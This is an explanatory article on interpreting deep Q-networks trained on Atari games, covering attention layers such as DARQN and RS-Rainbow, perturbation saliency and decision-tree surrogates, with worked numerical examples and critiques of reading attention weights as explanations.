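# Explaining deep Q-networks with attention maps and decision-tree surrogates

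## Deep Q-networks and what it means to explain one

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action available to a game-playing program will bring. The program then takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the first DQNs on seven Atari 2600 games, giving them only the screen, the score, the list of legal moves and a signal that the game had ended. A larger version appeared in *Nature* in 2015. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, it beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games, using the same architecture and tuning parameters throughout.

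For each screen, a DQN outputs a short list of numbers without any reasons for them. Researchers have tried to explain these numbers in two main ways. Some build an attention layer into the network, which gives each part of the input a weight, and draw the weights as a map over the screen. Others fit a simpler model, often a decision tree, to the network's outputs and interpret this model, called a surrogate, instead of the network. Judging either method requires knowing what the network computes.

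### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a loop. At each time step the agent (the program that acts) is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′. In an Atari game the reward is the change in score. Rewards count for less the further off they are: with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from now on is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

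The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. Because scores vary greatly in scale from game to game, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. A Q-value of 8 is therefore a discounted count of events that gain points minus events that lose them, and it can't be converted directly into points.

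Nobody can write down the true Q-values of an Atari game, so the network has to learn them from its own guesses. If the agent took action a in state s, received r and reached s′, the training target for Q(s,a) is

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. This is the Bellman target, after an equation that the true Q-values satisfy on average. If the game ends at s′, the target is r alone. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between the target and the current estimate.

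Suppose a game has two actions, left and right, and γ = 0.9. In state s the network estimates 7.0 for left and 7.5 for right, so the agent would normally go right. During training, though, it sometimes moves at random to explore. Suppose it goes left, earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state where the two estimates are 5 and 8. The target for going left is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is 1.2 above the current estimate, so the squared error is 1.44. If the update closes half the gap, the estimate for left rises to 7.6, and the agent will now normally go left in s, as long as the estimate for right hasn't changed. The target itself depends on an estimate, because the 8 came from the same kind of network.

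A network that learns from its own estimates can fail badly, so DQN training includes two precautions. A replay memory stores past transitions, and training on random samples of them breaks up the strong correlation between successive frames. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, the 2015 version also computes its targets with a frozen copy of the weights. It refreshes the copy only periodically, so that the target does not shift with every update.

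### From screen to action

A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network receives the last four. Preprocessing converts each 210 × 160 colour frame to grey, then shrinks and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels. In the 2013 network, the first layer slides 16 filters, each 8 pixels square, over this stack and produces maps of where their patterns occur. A second layer does the same to those maps with 32 filters. Such layers are called convolutional. A layer of 256 units then combines everything, and a final layer gives one Q-value for each legal action, from 4 to 18 of them depending on the game. One pass yields every Q-value, and the agent picks the action with the largest. The 2015 version, which became the standard design, has three convolutional layers.

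All of this arithmetic can be inspected, but doing so explains very little. The 2013 network's layer sizes give it about 677,000 weights in a four-action game, and 98 per cent of them feed the layer of 256 units. Each of those weights multiplies the response of one filter at one position, and its effect depends on all the other weights that feed the same unit. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says of image networks in general that individual weights lack obvious meanings. *Graying the black box* (2016), an early study of DQNs, lists other ways to interpret a network, such as finding the images that most activate a single unit or the pixels that most affect the predictions.

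Networks that label images have the same problem, but a person can at least check the label "cat" against the picture. An estimate of 7.6 for moving left cannot be checked against the screen, because it predicts reward that depends on later moves, including the agent's own, and that may arrive thousands of time steps later. Unlike image labels, a DQN's training targets change with its weights, and its own behaviour determines which states it trains on. A strange move may come from something in the current frame, which a heat map over that frame can reveal, but it may also come from a poor estimate for a later state that the agent seldom reached in training, which the heat map cannot show.

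### What an explanation can be about

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way of sorting them. Two distinctions are still common, and *TREX* (2026) sets out both. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the agent went left at a particular moment, while a global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model that a person can read directly, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training.

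The tools for DQNs do not fit neatly into these categories. A surrogate tree is global and post-hoc, but tracing a single state down its branches gives a local explanation, at least of the tree. An attention layer's weights are built in, since the network uses them to choose every move, but the convolutional layers beneath it remain opaque. Maps of those weights are usually local because the weights change with each input. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, sought a global explanation by having the network attend to a fixed store of learned patterns.

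Explaining a Q-value is different from explaining a choice. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, so its choice depends only on the differences between Q-values. If 5 were added to both estimates in the example above, they would become 12.6 and 12.5, and the agent would still go left. Something on the screen can therefore raise or lower every Q-value by the same large amount without affecting the agent's choice.

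Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give a chess position in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen takes no part in the tactic. Remove her, though, and the value of every move changes substantially, so a method that measures the change in one move's Q-value marks her as important. Their remedy is to turn the Q-values into shares that sum to one,

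P(s,a) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

and to measure the change in the share of the chosen move. Adding a constant to every Q-value multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leaves P as it was. They also mark down features that mainly rearrange the values of the other moves.

The difference appeared when forty chess players tried to solve fifteen puzzles. They solved 57 per cent with no map and 72 per cent with the new maps. With maps from two earlier methods, which do not isolate the chosen move in this way, they solved only 41 and 25 per cent. Stockfish is not a DQN, but the point about shifted values applies to any agent that chooses the action with the highest value.

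### Attention weights and saliency maps

Soft attention starts from a vector h that summarises the current state, and a set of items, which may be regions of the screen or stored patterns. Each item i has a key kᵢ, a vector to compare with h, and a value vᵢ to pass on. The layer computes

wᵢ = exp(h·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h·kⱼ),  output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

The first part is a softmax, the same operation that turned Q-values into shares. It converts the match scores h·kᵢ into positive weights that sum to one. Three regions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values are 10, 4 and 0, the output is about 7.6. Some networks compute the scores differently but use the same softmax and weighted sum. An attention map shows the weights but leaves out the values, which also determine how each region affects the output.

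A saliency map looks much like an attention map, and Saulières counts attention as one way of making one. The numbers in other kinds of saliency map, however, are computed outside the network. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of an output with respect to each input pixel, ∂Q(s,a)/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the Q-value would change if that pixel changed slightly. It is quick to compute and has an exact meaning. But according to Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, changing the image in the direction of the gradient tends to lead to images that no game would produce, and the maps are hard to interpret.

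They proposed perturbation saliency instead. For a point (i,j) on the screen, blend the frame with a blurred copy of itself under a soft round mask M centred on that point, so that a ball at (i,j) becomes a smudge while the rest of the frame stays sharp. Then run the network on the original state s and the altered state s′ and compare. For a DQN the score is

S(i,j) = ½ Σₐ (Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a))², where s′ = s ⊙ (1 − M) + blur(s) ⊙ M

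and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Repeating this across the screen, at every fifth pixel to save time, gives the map. The Q-values here are an adaptation: Greydanus and colleagues worked with a different type of agent, whose network outputs a preference for each action and one value for the state, and they measured changes in those. In the DQN form the score includes any shift common to all actions, so it maps what the Q-values depend on, which may not be what the choice depends on.

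Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained some agents with "hint pixels" at the top of the frame that encoded an expert agent's most likely move, and others with random values in the same place. The two groups played indistinguishably, but the first group's maps highlighted the hint pixels. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind. Without the maps, 35.5 per cent of the students judged the agent trained without useful hints to be more robust; with the maps, 58.1 per cent did.

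The method can therefore find a planted cue, but its maps are harder to interpret when no cue has been planted. In Pong, a strong agent's map covered its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball, while the agent lined up a winning shot. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting an opponent whose movements are fully predictable. That is plausible, but the map is only suggestive evidence, and *STACHE* (2025) cites later work in which saliency maps proved unreliable.

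### Trees, distillation and two ways to score a surrogate

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a state and ends in a leaf, which holds a constant, an action or a formula. The classic way to grow one is CART (classification and regression trees). It tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups most uniform, and repeats the search inside each group until a stopping rule applies. The most uniform groups are those with the least variance when the tree predicts a number, or the least mixed actions when it predicts an action.

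Suppose a network gives these Q-values for moving left in six states of a paddle game, where d is the ball's horizontal position minus the paddle's:

| d | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(s,left) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The mean is 5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 58. Splitting at d < 0 gives groups with means of 8 and 2, and the squared deviations within them add up to only 4. Splitting at d < −1.5 would leave a total of 21.25, so CART keeps d < 0. The tree now predicts a value of 8 for moving left if the ball is to the left of the paddle, and 2 otherwise.

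That is readable because d is a quantity a person understands. The same procedure on raw pixels would test whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold, which means nothing to a person. Many surrogates therefore work on a symbolic state, a short list of named quantities such as the ball's position and velocity, which somebody must first define or extract from the image. Even so, trees are the most common surrogate in reinforcement learning, with 17 works in Saulières's count.

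The tree is trained by distillation, which means training a surrogate on a trained network's outputs instead of the original labels. The network in this role is called the oracle. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) cite earlier results on labelled data, where a model trained on a large network's numerical outputs did substantially better than the same type of model trained on the hard labels. This might carry over to a DQN, because Q-values of 7.6 for left and 7.5 for right show that the two actions are nearly tied, which the label "left" alone would hide.

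Liu and colleagues score a surrogate in two ways. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's on a stated set of states. Play performance is the average reward earned when the surrogate chooses the actions, which can be compared with the network's. Perfect fidelity would guarantee identical play, but their experiments showed that a surrogate can match the network approximately and still play differently. In the two-action example, the network gives 7.6 and 7.5. A surrogate that gives 7.4 and 7.6 is off by at most 0.2 but picks the other action, while one that gives 12.6 and 12.5 is off by 5 on both and picks the same action. Most such reversals lose little reward, since the network rates the two actions almost equally. The most damaging mistakes happen in critical states, where a wrong action loses much of the future reward. If those states are rare, errors in them will barely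 affect an average taken over thousands of ordinary states.

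## The Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network: attention over regions of the screen

Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, a team from a hackathon called DeepHack.Game, put an attention layer inside a DQN in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2015). They wanted a smaller network that would train faster, and a way to see which parts of the screen it was using. Their network, DARQN, divides the screen into 49 regions and gives each one a weight at every time step. These weights are easy to draw over the frame, but it is harder to work out how much of a decision they account for, because that depends on what the rest of the network does with the weighted regions.

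### From the frame to the Q-values

DARQN extends the Deep Recurrent Q-Network (DRQN), an earlier variant of the DQN. An ordinary DQN can use only the last four frames. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, built DRQN by feeding the network one frame at a time and replacing the layer after the convolutions with an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information from one time step to the next. Sorokin and colleagues added an attention layer between the convolutions and the LSTM.

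Three convolutional layers first turn a single 84 × 84 grey frame into 256 feature maps, each a grid of 7 × 7 numbers. The 256 numbers at one position of the grid form a vector vᵢ that describes one region, so there are 49 vectors. (The regions overlap, and each covers far more of the screen than one cell of the grid suggests.)

The attention layer then scores each region, using its vector and hₜ₋₁, the LSTM's output from the previous time step. The usual softmax turns the scores eᵢ into weights wᵢ, and the weighted sum of the region vectors is the context vector zₜ:

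eᵢ = a · tanh(A vᵢ + W hₜ₋₁ + b)

zₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

Training sets the matrices A and W and the vectors a and b. The context vector is all that the LSTM receives from the current frame. In its standard form, the LSTM updates a memory mₜ and computes an output hₜ:

mₜ = f ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + u ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(mₜ)

Here g is the new content, and f, u and o are gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much to output. The LSTM computes g and the gates from zₜ and hₜ₋₁. A last linear layer gives one Q-value for each action,

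Q(sₜ,a) = qₐ · hₜ + dₐ

and hₜ also goes back to the attention layer, which uses it to score the regions of the next frame. The whole network trains in the same way as a DQN.

Averaging reduces 49 × 256 = 12,544 numbers to 256, which is why the network is small. For Seaquest, a game with 18 actions, it has 845,171 adjustable parameters, compared with 1,693,362 for the DQN. But averaging discards position, because the equations treat all regions alike. If two regions swapped vectors, zₜ would stay the same. The LSTM can receive the ball's location only if the vector for the ball's region happens to encode it, for instance because a wall is nearby. A person can see the location of each weight on an attention map, but the layer does not pass that location to the LSTM.

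### Soft and hard attention

The version above is soft attention. Sorokin and colleagues took it and an alternative, hard attention, from *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), which describes a program that writes captions for photographs. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities, draws one region at random and passes on only that region's vector. If two regions have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, soft attention always passes on the same blend of both, while hard attention passes on the first region's vector about seven times in ten and the second's otherwise.

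Soft attention can learn by ordinary backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Raising the score eᵢ slightly moves the context vector at the rate

∂z/∂eᵢ = wᵢ (vᵢ − z)

that is, towards region i's vector and away from the current average. A single backward pass therefore tells the network how to adjust the scores of all 49 regions.

A random draw has no such derivative, so the hard version uses a policy-gradient rule. It compares how well things went after the draw with how well the network expected them to go:

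θ ← θ + α (Y − G) ∇ log wᵢ

Here θ is the attention layer's parameters, α is the step size, i is the sampled region, Y is the Bellman target, and G is a prediction of Y from a small extra layer. If G is 5, a Y of 6 makes region i more likely to be chosen in similar situations, and a Y of 4 makes it less likely. Sorokin and colleagues print the bracket as G − Y, but that would make successful regions less likely to be chosen, which contradicts their description of the rule.

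This training signal is much poorer. Each step yields one number about one region, which also reflects the moves and luck that follow. To help the hard version, the team started its convolutional layers from those of a trained soft model. At each time step, they also had a one-half probability of using the soft average instead of the draw, which reduces the noise. They also tried an entropy term that rewards spreading the probabilities out, but it brought no improvement.

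The hard version still did worse than the soft one on four games of five. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface regularly for air, and the hard agent never learned to surface. Sorokin and colleagues blame the tendency of policy-gradient training to settle into a local optimum, a way of playing that no small change improves. But on three captioning datasets, Xu and colleagues found that hard attention equalled or beat soft attention on every BLEU score, a measure of overlap with captions written by people. The noisy rule was probably harder to use in DARQN because DARQN learns from its own shifting estimates of reward, while a captioning program learns from fixed reference captions.

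That also made the network harder to explain, since a purely hard attention layer would let through exactly one region per frame, and a map of it would leave little room for interpretation.

### Results on five games

Sorokin and colleagues trained each network for 5 million steps and tested it after every 50,000, with the agent moving at random 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the best average reward per game that each network reached in 100 tests.

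| Game | DQN | DRQN | DARQN, soft | DARQN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 11 | 20 |
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 7,263 | 3,005 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 650 | 558 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 197 | 128 |
| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 5,356 | 2,510 |

Soft DARQN clearly beat the DQN on Seaquest and Gopher, tied on Tutankham and lost on Space Invaders and Breakout. It beat the DRQN on every game except Breakout, even though the DRQN updated its weights at every step and DARQN only at every fourth. The training runs were short compared with the 10 million iterations Hausknecht and Stone had used, so the scores may reflect early progress more than final strength. Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, judged that earlier attempts to add attention to reinforcement learning had brought no significant improvement.

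The Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network did much worse than the DQN on Breakout. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that the four-frame sequences used to train the LSTM were too short. Sequences of ten frames helped somewhat, but neither version caught up with the DQN. Another cause may be that the average loses position, which matters in Breakout because the paddle has to be where the ball comes down, but the team did not test this.

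### What the team read off the maps

Sorokin and colleagues drew the maps by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of weights to the size of the frame and laying it over the game as bright patches. In Breakout, the soft model's patch followed the ball's path. In Seaquest, it lay mostly on the oxygen gauge and partly on nearby enemies, then moved to the submarine as it surfaced. The hard model's patch reacted at once when the ball briefly vanished in Breakout, and in Seaquest it stayed on an enemy until the enemy was destroyed. They concluded that the maps give some insight into the logic of the agent's behaviour.

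The frames are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such patterns occurred. The Breakout map is also awkward for the paper's conclusion, because the attended patch follows the ball, as a person would hope, but the agent's average reward was only 11, compared with 241 for the DQN.

Mousavi, Schukat and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments*, checked the maps of a very similar network more systematically. Three people who were not expert players watched recordings of the agent's games and clicked where they thought a player should look. The researchers measured how many standard deviations the map's value at each click was above the map's average. The attention maps scored 1.33 for Breakout, 0.85 for Pong and 0.19 for Phoenix, where a standard program that picks out visually conspicuous areas scored 0.27. The attention maps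 scored higher than that program on the other four games. Agreement with the clicks makes a map plausible to people, but it is not evidence of what caused the agent's moves.

### A weight is not a contribution

It is tempting to infer that a decision rests on the region with the highest weight. Suppose there are only two regions and two actions, the memory is empty, and the Q-values depend linearly on the context vector. Region A has weight 0.7, and its vector is worth 5 to either action. Region B has weight 0.3, and its vector is worth 2 to moving left and nothing to moving right. Then

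Q(s,left) = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1

Q(s,right) = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5

The agent goes left because of a gap of 0.6, and all of this gap comes from B. Region A adds 3.5 to both actions and so cannot favour either, yet on the map it is more than twice as bright as B. In general, if Q(s,a) = qₐ · z, the gap between actions a and b is

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = Σᵢ wᵢ (qₐ − q_b) · vᵢ

An attention map shows only the first factor, wᵢ. The second can be zero for a bright region and large for a dim one.

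Researchers who study language models have made part of this point. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, note that an attention weight gives the proportion read from an item, not how strongly the item supports a prediction. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) shows that items with longer vectors contribute more to the sum than their weights suggest. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply the attention weight by the length of the item's vector relative to the output and by the cosine of the angle between the two. To compare this measure with others, they removed the words that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which words mattered.

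Their measure describes the layer's output better than the raw weight does, but it doesn't necessarily explain the choice of action. If the vectors in the example are the effects on the two actions, (5, 5) for A and (2, 0) for B, the measure credits A with 92 per cent of the output and B with 8 per cent. This describes the choice less accurately than the original 70 and 30, because A affects both actions equally and only B favours one over the other. Explaining a choice requires measuring each region's effect on the difference between the actions, as the formula for the gap does.

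Region A influences the gap indirectly because the weights sum to one. A's weight of 0.7 leaves only 0.3 for B. If A's score fell very low, B's weight would rise to nearly 1 and the gap would grow to nearly 2. A therefore contributes nothing to the gap when the weights are held fixed, but removing A from the screen could still change the gap.

In DARQN, the context vector z passes through the LSTM's gates before the Q-values are computed, so the difference between two actions' Q-values, Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), does not split exactly into one part per region. A gradient can approximate region i's share as wᵢvᵢ · ∂(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/∂z, where wᵢ is the region's attention weight and vᵢ is its feature vector, but the published maps show only wᵢ.

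### What the memory adds

DARQN receives only one frame at a time, so it can respond to the direction of a moving ball only through its LSTM. If two frames are identical but the ball is rising in one and falling in the other, the Q-values can differ only because hₜ₋₁ and mₜ₋₁ differ. The attention maps may also differ, since hₜ₋₁ helps to score the regions, but neither map can show where the ball was before. The LSTM can also retain old information over many frames. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35 per cent of a stored number remains after ten frames.

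Hausknecht and Stone showed that memory can help a great deal even without attention. In their version of Pong, each frame had a 50 per cent chance of being blank. The DRQN averaged 12.1 points, against −9.9 for the network without an LSTM. Individual units in the LSTM responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing it. An attention map would have nothing to highlight on a blank frame, even if the agent made a good move.

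Some recurrent agents hardly need the screen. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) reduced trained Atari agents to small state machines and found that two of them ignored the image. The Freeway agent always moved up, and the Bowling agent played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop. The agents for Breakout and Space Invaders used both memory and the screen. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) studied seven Atari games without randomness and found that every agent could be reduced to a version that ignored the screen and performed just as well. An attention layer in such an agent would still give each frame 49 weights that sum to one, and its map would look as informative as any other. DARQN's agents probably relied on the screen more, because the random moves in their tests would disrupt a fixed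 sequence.

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) showed that irrelevant past observations can corrupt a recurrent agent's behaviour, so the source of a mistake may not appear in the current frame.

### The case for attention maps

The dispute over attention as explanation began with text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied a model that classified a film review as negative with most of its attention on "waste". They moved the attention to other words, notably "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Over a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient saliency averaged about 0.37 when a recurrent layer mixed the words together before the attention layer, and about 0.65 when each word entered separately. DARQN's recurrent layer comes after the attention, so its maps may suffer less from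 this problem, although its convolutions also mix neighbouring parts of the screen.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Setting the weights by hand breaks that link, so the substitute weights do not describe anything the model would do. They regard attention as one of several possible explanations. They also proposed testing whether learned weights matter by making all weights equal, retraining the model, and measuring how much performance drops. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on medical records of possible diabetes patients, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. Where equal weights do as well as learned ones, the learned weights explain little. For DARQN, this test would mean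 retraining with a weight of 1/49 for every region. Comparing DARQN with the DRQN would not isolate the effect of the learned weights, because the two also differ in their feature maps and update schedules.

The reply is especially strong for game-playing agents. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent that could see the game only through an attention layer. They argued that the layer's output lets us directly observe the information the agent uses to choose each action. The network uses its attention weights in choosing a move, whereas perturbation saliency can only estimate a region's importance from outside the network.

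This makes low weights more informative than high ones. If a region has a weight of 0.001, only a thousandth of its vector entered the context vector on that frame, so its direct contribution was small unless the vector was very large. With a weight of 0.7, much of the vector went through, but the later layers may have used it to raise every Q-value equally. Even a low weight only limits what the region contributed on that frame, since the LSTM may already hold what the region contained a moment earlier.

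## Later attention maps: which pixels they really cover

Sorokin and colleagues drew their maps by enlarging a 7 × 7 grid of weights to the size of the game frame. Each weight refers to an area much larger than one grid cell, and the enlargement can put it in the wrong place, so the maps are less precise than their smooth patches of light make them look. Several later teams trained new agents whose maps avoid some of these faults. Another team added an attention layer to a DQN it had already trained.

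### What one cell of the grid covers

The standard DQN has three convolutional layers. The first slides filters 8 pixels wide across the 84 × 84 frame in steps of 4, so they fit in (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions in each direction. The same arithmetic gives 9 positions for the second layer and 7 for the third.

The patch of screen that a cell covers grows with each layer. A first-layer cell covers a patch 8 pixels wide. A second-layer cell combines four neighbouring first-layer cells, whose patches start 4 pixels apart, so it covers 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels. A third-layer cell combines three neighbouring second-layer cells, whose patches start 8 pixels apart, so it covers 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels.

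| Layer | Filter | Step | Grid | Patch seen by one cell | Distance between patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 | 8 × 8 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 | 20 × 20 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 | 36 × 36 pixels | 8 pixels |

A cell's receptive field, the patch of the frame that can affect it, here contains 1,296 of the frame's 7,056 pixels, or about 18 per cent. The patches overlap so much that a pixel at the centre of the screen lies in 25 of the 49, while a pixel in the corner lies in only one. A high attention weight can therefore come from anything in nearly a fifth of the frame, and many cells can respond to the same ball. Pixels in the middle of a patch usually matter more because they connect to the cell by 16 routes through the filters, while a pixel in the patch's corner connects by only one, but the trained filter weights can override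 this.

Enlarging the grid also puts most weights in the wrong place. Seven cells stretched over 84 pixels are each 12 pixels wide, so the centre of the leftmost cell is 6 pixels from the left edge of the frame, while the centre of the patch it covers is 18 pixels from that edge. The map therefore shows the weight 12 pixels too far to the left, which is a seventh of the screen's width. The middle column has no such error, and the rightmost column appears 12 pixels too far to the right.

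### Region-Sensitive Rainbow

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, rejected simply enlarging the attention map as "highly inaccurate" and used gradients to trace the attention weights back to the pixels. Their agent, RS-Rainbow, adds an attention module to Rainbow, a DQN with six later improvements. It still chooses moves by their Q-values, but it is a new agent that must be trained from scratch.

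The convolutional layers turn four frames into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, I. Two small layers then give every cell two scores, which form two score maps, A₁ and A₂. In most of the games a softmax turns each score map into weights, P₁ and P₂, and the network multiplies the features by them:

F = P₁ ⊙ I + P₂ ⊙ I = (P₁ + P₂) ⊙ I

DARQN adds all the regions together at this point, but RS-Rainbow leaves the 49 scaled vectors in place, so the later layers still receive their positions. The right-hand side of the equation shows that those layers never receive the two maps separately, so a region with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 has the same effect as one with weights of 0.2 and 0.5.

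To draw a map, Yang and colleagues take its highest-scoring cell and compute how fast that score would change with each pixel:

Gₙ = ∂ maxₗ Aₙ,ₗ / ∂(pixels)

Yang and colleagues then black out every pixel where the derivative of the attention score is zero. The derivative is always zero outside the cell's receptive field, so the map is in the right place, but it can still fill a patch 36 pixels wide. They acknowledge that their maps span a large area and cannot pick out individual objects. Because the derivative is of the attention score and not a Q-value, it shows which pixels would make the network weight the region more heavily, which may not be the pixels that would change its move.

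In the racing game Enduro, one map stayed on the player's car and the other usually lay on the road ahead. Once the agent had passed the day's quota of cars and driving earned no more reward, it stopped, and both maps moved to the flags that mark a completed day. Near dawn it accelerated before any reward was available, while one map lay on the mountains and sky. Yang and colleagues infer that the agent recognised dawn by its colours. This inference is plausible, but they support it with example frames and report no test in which they altered the sky.

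RS-Rainbow scored higher than the team's re-run of Rainbow on seven of eight games and tied on Pong. Some of the gains depend on using that re-run as the baseline. In Space Invaders, RS-Rainbow scored 19,670 and the re-run scored 3,001, but the original Rainbow had scored 18,789.

### Free-Lunch Saliency: sharper maps and lower scores

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, wanted attention maps that would not reduce an agent's performance. Their agents use the DQN's convolutional layers but train with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns action probabilities instead of Q-values. The results are therefore relevant to a DQN's convolutional layers but not to its Q-values.

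Their Sparse model multiplies each cell of the 7 × 7 grid by a positive weight. The weights don't have to sum to one, so a high weight for one region does not lower the others. To draw the map, the researchers paint each cell's whole receptive field with a brightness proportional to the cell's weight and add the brightness where fields overlap. This shows the true extent of each patch, but it exaggerates the brightness of the middle of the screen. If all 49 weights were equal, a pixel at the centre would be 25 times as bright as one in the corner.

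Sparse played about as well as the same network without attention, with 624 points against 618 in Breakout and 6,634 against 6,949 in Beam Rider. A second model, Dense, has smaller receptive fields and produces much crisper maps, but it scored only 532 in Breakout and 866 in Beam Rider. Dense keeps so many cells that it fits in memory only if the network sums them after the attention layer, as DARQN does. When the researchers added the same step to Sparse, its scores fell to 520 and 3,356, so the summing probably accounts for part of Dense's lower scores.

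DARQN scored only 11 in Breakout, but Nikulin and colleagues trained a version of it without the LSTM that scored 601. Averaging the regions therefore does not prevent an agent from playing Breakout well, at least with PPO. DARQN's recurrent training is a more likely cause of its low score.

Nikulin and colleagues also tried putting the attention module directly after the first convolutional layer, where each cell covers only 8 × 8 pixels. The agent played about as well, but its maps were less coherent. A patch of that size is often too small to tell objects apart, so a finer grid does not necessarily give a more meaningful map.

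### The Interpretable Feature Extractor: keeping the mask on the object

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, worked out the displacement in general. Take a frame W pixels wide and a layer whose windows are L pixels wide and S pixels apart. For a pixel at distance l from the start of window m, counting from zero, their formula can be rearranged as

D = (mS + l) − (m + l/L) × S / (1 + (S − L)/W)

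The first term is the pixel's true position, and the second is its position in the enlarged map. The three DQN layers together act like one layer with L = 36 and S = 8. With W = 84, the last fraction is 12, the width of an enlarged cell. The error at the centre of the first window is then 12 pixels, as found above. If the windows do not overlap, L equals S and D is always zero.

Their Interpretable Feature Extractor therefore begins with non-overlapping convolutions. A softmax gives each small patch a weight, and the network multiplies the patch's features by that weight. Ordinary overlapping convolutions follow, because a network with only non-overlapping ones learns less well. Pham and Cangelosi trained the design inside a version of Rainbow on 57 Atari games and tested it in another kind of agent on a few games.

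The mean and median headings in the paper's table of scores seem to be swapped, since a few very high scores normally pull the mean far above the median. If so, the new agent's median was 157 per cent of the human level and its mean 944 per cent, compared with 146 and 955 per cent for a similar agent with attention and overlapping convolutions. With the non-overlapping stage alone, the median fell to 134 per cent and the mean to 896 per cent. The alignment therefore does little harm to the scores as long as the second stage is present.

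The evidence that the maps are easier to understand is weaker. Pham and Cangelosi looked at the maps for all 57 games and judged them clear and accurate, noting that no standard benchmark exists. The design also makes sharp maps likely, largely regardless of the agent's strategy. Each patch's score depends only on the pixels inside that patch, and the softmax compares the scores. Two patches with identical pixels therefore always get the same weight, even if one shows a ghost about to catch the player and the other a ghost across the maze. The mask may work partly as an object detector, with later layers determining which object matters.

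### "What" and "where" queries

DARQN averages over regions, which loses their positions. Mott and colleagues solved this by attaching a fixed location code to each cell of a 27 × 20 grid. At each step, an LSTM produces four queries, each with its own attention map. A query can match a cell's contents, its location code or both. It can therefore match an enemy and retrieve its location, or match the area in front of the car and retrieve its contents.

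The queries depend only on the LSTM's previous state, not on the current frame. When the researchers replaced them with fixed learned queries, the median score over seven games fell from 541 to 275 per cent of the human level. The agent outputs action probabilities and one value for the state, so it is not a Q-network. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) uses queries in Q-learning, with one for each action. One part of that network estimates the value of the state, and another estimates how much better or worse each action is. This separates what raises all the Q-values from what favours one action.

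Two tests by Mott and colleagues support their attention maps. In the first, they set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. Scores in four games did not fall, so the agent was not collecting much information from the areas that are dark on the maps. In the second, they pasted a fish into the Seaquest image at a time and place where none had appeared in training, and the agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired.

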